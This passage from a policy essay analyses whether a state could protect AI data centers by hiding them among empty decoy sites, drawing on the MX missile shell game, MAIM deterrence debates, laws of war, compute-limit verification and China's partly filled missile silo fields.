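| 0 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 78% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29% | Less than 0.1 |

Much of the protection is lost because the rival learns which sites are empty. After five years, it has typically identified about 14 of the 20 surplus sites and has enough strikes for all the remaining sites. The state could slow this by letting fewer people inside. With ten informed people per site instead of 50, it would take five years to lose as much secrecy as the table shows after one. The state could also plant false informants to make the rival doubt the real ones.

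The state could make the rival's list out of date by moving the chips, but it would have to be able to move all five sets, with imitation convoys to hide where they went. If it moved only one set and the rival knew of 14 empty sites, at least 13 of them would still be empty. Moving all five sets once a year would take each filled site out of service for a month. The lost use would cost roughly $350 million, about as much as running one and a half more surplus sites, before paying for the work itself.

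As with the MX missile, reshuffling would gain the state almost nothing if a sensor could soon find the new locations or an informant knew the whole plan.

A state can move its computing to a different site with the least extra effort when it buys new chips. Teague and colleagues say that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, although owners usually keep their chips for longer. The state could install the new chips at a former surplus site and retire the old ones where they stood. It would have to make most of those deliveries anyway, and it would avoid shutting down its best computers for a move. But if it replaced its chips only every four years, outsiders would have learned what about 63 percent of the sites held by the time the new chips arrived.

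## How a rival and an inspection regime would respond

A rival that cannot find the filled sites can still attack the project in ways that surplus sites do not prevent. Surplus sites also complicate arms control, because an inspector who confirms that a building is empty also tells the rival not to waste a weapon on it.

### The rival's other options

In the earlier example, a state has filled five of its 25 sites and its rival can make 12 strikes. The rival could buy 13 more and hit every site, or it could use its 12 strikes, replace them and attack again. The MX calculations treat the attack as a single exchange, but a conventional war can last for months. On average, 2.6 filled sites would survive the first wave. A second wave of 12 would leave one site, with a one-in-five chance that it is filled. Against a rival that can replace its weapons, the surplus sites gain the state only the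 time between waves, which it could use to bring in air defenses or move some chips.

Attacking all the sites would be a greater escalation than attacking a few. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large-scale attack on many data centers at the top of their ladder of attacks, a level above other strikes on data centers. Surplus sites might therefore deter a rival that wants a limited strike. OTA saw some deterrent value even in an MX system too small to survive, since the Soviets would have had to use a large part of their force to destroy a smaller part of the American one. But it thought they might accept this unfavorable exchange if they had plenty of small warheads. A rival with many cheap drones could do the same against data centers.

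Power plants and substations are attractive targets because one of them may serve several sites. If the 25 sites share five substations, five strikes cut off grid power to all of them, and the attacker does not need to know which sites are filled. Surplus sites make sharing more likely, because the state has to find connections for 2,500 megawatts instead of 500, and shared connections cost less. The damage would be less lasting than that from a direct hit, since the chips survive and can run on backup generators if the site has enough of them.

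A power shortage could also expose the filled sites. Suppose attacks on the grid leave the state with 500 megawatts, just enough to run its five filled sites. If it sends all the power to them, a thermal camera will show five warm sites and 20 cold ones. If it divides the power equally among all 25 to hide which are filled, the filled sites get 100 megawatts between them, a fifth of what they need. The rival gains either way, and might get the same result by hacking the grid.

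Surplus sites give better protection against a strike before the chips arrive. If the rival destroys 12 of 25 empty shells, 13 remain. The state needs only five, so the rival would have to destroy 21 to leave it with too few. The chips are a better early target, whether at the factory, on a ship or in storage. If the state sent every shipment to a central warehouse to hide where the chips go next, its newest chips would be in one building with nothing to disguise it.

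Hackers and insiders hardly need to know where the real data centers are. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could spy on AI projects at most companies using only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Saboteurs could then poison the training data or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. Training runs vary unpredictably even when nothing is wrong, so the developers might blame the damage on bad luck. The same break-in could also reveal which sites are real, since the software that assigns work may well record the chips' locations.

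More sites also give the rival more people to recruit. If 50 people know what each site contains, 25 sites provide 1,250 potential informants, compared with 250 for five sites. If all 25 sites use the same cooling controls, one flaw could let an attacker shut down every filled site at once. The surplus sites might serve as honeypots, where intruders waste time on the controls of an empty building, but the state would first have to equip those sites with convincing networks.

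Finally, the rival might threaten something other than the data centers, or steal the finished model. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, because a model is a set of files. Surplus sites would not prevent theft. They are most useful against a rival that has few long-range weapons and no good way into the developers' networks, which probably does not describe China or the United States.

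### Whether concealment makes an attack less likely

The argument that concealment is stabilizing comes from nuclear strategy. OTA expected that if the MX could survive an attack, American leaders could wait out a crisis without fearing the loss of their missiles. Soviet leaders would gain little by striking first, and would have less reason to fear an American first strike.

The same reasoning applies to data centers up to a point. A rival has reason to attack if

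chance of success × value of success > cost of attacking

In the 25-site example, surplus sites cut the chance of destroying all five filled sites with 12 strikes from 100 percent to 1.5 percent. If only complete destruction counts as success, the attack is worthwhile only if the rival values success at least 67 times as much as what it would lose by attacking. Those losses may also grow, since a wider attack invites harsher retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But a rival that acquires 25 strikes again has a 100 percent chance of destroying all five filled sites, and destroying only some of them may be enough for its purposes.

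The argument is also weaker for data centers than for missiles, because surplus sites would make an attack less likely to succeed without reducing the rival's reasons for wanting one. A missile that survives an attack deters the attacker and threatens nobody who doesn't attack, but an AI project that survives continues developing the technology that frightened the rival.

The opposing argument is that concealment denies information to a rival that would otherwise hold back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is easy to see coming and to trace, while a state might miss an AI project in concealed data centers or one spread over many sites. Even if it could see the buildings, it might not be able to judge how dangerous the AI was. Progress also comes in small steps, so there is no obvious moment to act. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks most of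 what made nuclear deterrence work.

Surplus sites would also lead a rival to overestimate the project, because decoys that mislead it about which sites to attack also mislead it about how much computing the state has. The state in the example runs 500 megawatts of computers but appears to run 2,500. A rival that would have tolerated 500 megawatts might attack because it believes there are 2,500. It could correct its estimate using data on chip production and imports, but only if it trusted those figures.

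Two commenters defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. The first, writing as a MAIM paper author, proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and thought that such an effort would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The second conceded that nuclear deterrence is much more stable, but argued that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of computing. This commenter added that states valuing this mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralized and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing.

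The first reply answers the objection only if the rival has spies or hackers inside the project. Thousands of AIs doing research would spend much of their time on inference, and from outside, the electricity use of inference looks much like that of an ordinary cloud service. The second reply is more persuasive, but it depends on states agreeing to disclose the information that surplus sites would hide.

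Wildeford and Delaney also sketch an alternative in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to tell how advanced those projects were and where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It is the closest this debate comes to an argument for surplus sites, although they do not mention decoys.

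Concealment could also endanger bystanders, because a rival that cannot tell which sites matter may decide to treat every large data center as a target. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that rivals can spare data centers that only run consumer services. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments.

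This danger was much worse under the MX plan, because each of the 4,600 shelters would have drawn a nuclear warhead. OTA calculated that fallout from an attack on the shelters alone could kill from under 5 million to over 20 million civilians, depending largely on the wind. Since the Soviets would probably have attacked silos, bomber bases and ports at the same time, the shelters would have added from under 1 million to 5 million deaths to a total of 25 million to 50 million. Conventional strikes on data centers would kill far fewer people, but every surplus site would still expose its workers and neighbors to attack.

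The argument for concealment is strongest in a war like the one in the Gulf, where the attacker wants to do damage and does not fear what the computers may produce. In a race to superintelligence, the critics of concealment have the better case, unless the state can show how much computing power it has without revealing where it is.

### What the laws of war allow

Decoys are lawful. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists them as permitted ruses, along with camouflage and misinformation. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards ruses as lawful under the customary rules that bind every state, provided they break no other rule. The Protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, such as by posing as a civilian. A surplus site is made to look like a more valuable target than it is, so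 using one would not normally be perfidy.

A data center counts as civilian unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that helps an army choose targets would probably meet both conditions. One training a general-purpose model that the army might use in two years is much harder to classify.

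An attacker must also do everything feasible to verify its target and, when in doubt, presume that a building normally used by civilians is civilian. It must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage it expects. In the 25-site example, each site has an 80 percent chance of being empty, which lowers the expected advantage of striking it. The law does not specify how high that chance must be before a strike becomes illegal, and the attacker could argue that the deception left it no better way to reach the real targets.

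The defender must also, as far as feasible, avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas, and it may never use civilians as a shield. Surplus sites in a desert would raise few difficulties, and Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend remote locations for large AI data centers. Hiding filled sites among a city's commercial data centers or renting surplus halls to unsuspecting companies would be much harder to justify.

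The United States and Iran have signed the Protocol but not ratified it, although many of these rules bind them as customary law. The rules all govern conduct during a war. Whether a state may start one is governed by the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A rival would struggle to claim self-defense, because it would have to describe a training run as an armed attack.

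### Counting MX missiles without locating them

In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which limited the number of missile launchers each side could have. Each side would check the other's numbers mainly by satellite. The MX plan therefore had to show the Soviets how many missiles there were while hiding which shelters held them.

The MX design suggests how a rival could count missiles without learning where they are. Secretly adding a second missile to a cluster would have required digging through its earth banks, and a satellite might detect the work. To allow a count, crews could remove the roof plugs from all 23 shelters so the Soviets could look inside by satellite, then replace the plugs and reshuffle the missile. The Soviets would have confirmed that the cluster held one missile, but their information about its position would be out of date.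 OTA mentions verification as a possible reason for moving missiles.

SALT II banned new fixed launchers, but the two governments disagreed about what counted as one. The Soviet Union counted every MX shelter, while the United States counted only the equipment that traveled with the missile, arguing that a shelter could not launch anything without it. They never settled the argument. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its debate on the treaty, and neither country ratified it.

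OTA worried more about the Soviets building a similar system. They would have shelters, roads, trained crews and communications for many more missiles than a treaty allowed. They could openly abandon the treaty and quickly install missiles from storage, which arms controllers call *breakout*, or secretly add a few extra missiles. Ordinary silos made cheating harder because satellites could see them under construction. Each hidden missile would also matter more under a low treaty limit.

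Preventing this would have required both countries to cooperate in the counting more closely than they ever had. The Americans had to devise procedures for their own shelters that they would also accept for a Soviet system. OTA expected negotiators to include some useful but inessential procedures so that the essential ones would survive the bargaining.

The plan would also have weakened the American negotiating position, because its success depended on a limit on Soviet warheads and the Soviets could have demanded concessions in return for one. A freeze on new weapons would have been hard to arrange too. The United States would have needed the Soviets to stop adding warheads while it kept building shelters, and they would have had little reason to stop first.

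Missiles on surface ships show how verification can defeat concealment. According to OTA, SALT II banned them because negotiators found no way to count the missiles reliably while keeping the ships reasonably safe. Giving the ships distinctive features would have helped the other side count them, but also follow them. Confining the ships to certain waters would have made it easier for an attacker to find them.

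### Limits on computing

An agreement to limit AI computing would raise the same dispute as the MX shelters over what to count. If it limited data-center capacity, all 25 sites would count, as the Soviets wanted all 4,600 shelters to count, and the state would use 2,500 megawatts of its allowance to run 500 megawatts of computers. If the agreement limited chips, the surplus sites would not count against the limit, but someone would have to confirm that they were empty.

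| What the agreement limits | Do surplus sites count? | What an inspector has to check | What a rival learns about targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center capacity | Yes | Buildings, substations and cooling plant | Little that satellites do not already show |
| Total number of chips | No | Factory and import records, and a search for undeclared chips | The total, and more if inspectors search the sites |
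| Chips at each site | No | The inside of every hall | Which sites are filled |
| Type of work, such as large training runs | No | Equipment at the filled sites | Which sites are filled, and perhaps which matter most |

Surplus sites would also make breakout easier. The state in the example could add 2,000 megawatts of computers about as fast as it could install chips, without waiting for new buildings or grid connections. A limit that ignored chips in storage would therefore be nearly worthless.

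The easiest way to verify the total number of chips without revealing anything about individual sites would be for inspectors to count chips as they leave the factory and subtract those that wear out. This count would miss smuggled chips and those made before the agreement, and a state with its own chip industry would have to open its factories to inspectors.

Random inspections for undeclared chips work badly when there are so few sites. Suppose an agreement allows a state to fill five of its 25 sites, and it secretly fills ten. If inspectors open ten sites at random, they have only about an 11 percent chance of finding the six filled sites needed to prove a violation. They could treat four or more as grounds for suspicion, which would catch this state about two times in three but wrongly suspect an honest one about 6 percent of the time.

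Inspections would also take away much of an honest state's protection. If a rival with 12 strikes learned the results of those ten visits, it would hit the filled sites the inspectors had found and use its remaining strikes on the 15 sites they had not opened. An average of 0.9 filled sites would survive instead of 2.6. The state could restore this protection by moving its computers after the inspection, but that would take weeks, while the MX crews would have needed hours.

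Inspectors might instead visit all 25 sites and report only whether the total was within the limit. The rival would have to trust the inspectors' report, and the state would have to trust them to keep what they saw secret for years. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors to confirm that a facility is not building a dangerous model. An AI could examine a site's code and commands and issue a simple verdict without passing on anything else. They call the idea speculative. The same method could produce a total, but both states would need to be sure that the AI was honest and that nobody could later extract the locations from it. That assurance would be hard to reach because each state fears the other's AI.

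A verified total with secret locations is therefore possible in principle, and factory records are the most practical place to start.

### China's silo fields

China may already have many surplus missile silos. In 2021 several private groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, revealed three new silo fields with room for up to 320 intercontinental missiles. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, whose team found the first field, was one of some analysts who thought China might be planning a shell game like the MX scheme, with a small number of missiles hidden among many silos.

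Later evidence shows that China has filled a substantial share of the new silos. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military, "at least some" of them held missiles, and the 2025 edition raised the estimate to more than 100. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* counts 350 new launchers, including 30 silos at older fields. If close to 100 silos at the three large fields are loaded, those fields have about two empty silos for every loaded one. MX would have had 22 empty shelters for every missile.

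Even that ratio would greatly increase the number of warheads needed for an attack. With two warheads for each target, the United States would need 200 if it knew which silos held the 100 missiles and 640 if it had to attack all 320 silos. The 640 warheads are about two-fifths of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side until it expired in February 2026. If each warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying its target, only about two of the 100 missiles would survive, but 440 of the 640 warheads would have been aimed at empty silos.

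Protection from attack seems to be China's main purpose. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, concludes that China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it fears that American weapons and missile defenses could leave it unable to retaliate. That fear is consistent with a shell game, but it also fits a plan to fill every silo and launch the missiles before incoming warheads arrive. The Pentagon says China is working on the ability to do this, and Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch. China also fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as a sign that it could do the same from silos. An empty silo is useless for launching on warning, so this evidence counts somewhat against a permanent shell game.

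The number of missiles is consistent with both explanations. According to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, a Ukrainian news report, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had about 400 intercontinental missiles, no more than the year before, and could have up to 700 by 2035. Another 300 would be more than enough to fill the remaining silos, although China may put some of them on trucks. The empty silos could be decoys only until their missiles arrive, as surplus data centers would be if a state built them early and filled them later.

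Outsiders also disagree about the purpose of China's buildup. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production, and Zhang puts the number at 620, up from about 290 in 2019. Zhang sees a larger version of the old strategy of surviving an attack and striking back, while some American officials and analysts see a bid for parity with the United States. Empty silos encourage the second view, because a cautious rival will plan for a time when they are full. A state with surplus data centers should expect rivals to suspect that it intends to fill them too.

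Inspections are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A draft of the 2025 Pentagon report described by Taipei Times (2025) found "no appetite" in Beijing for arms control talks, and China has dismissed accounts of its buildup as attempts to smear it. The published estimates do not show whether China moves missiles between silos, whether the empty ones contain decoys, or how many of the loaded missiles carry warheads. They also give a total without identifying the loaded silos. If American intelligence can identify them, it has good reason to keep that secret, as the Soviets would have had if they could tell which shelters held MX missiles.
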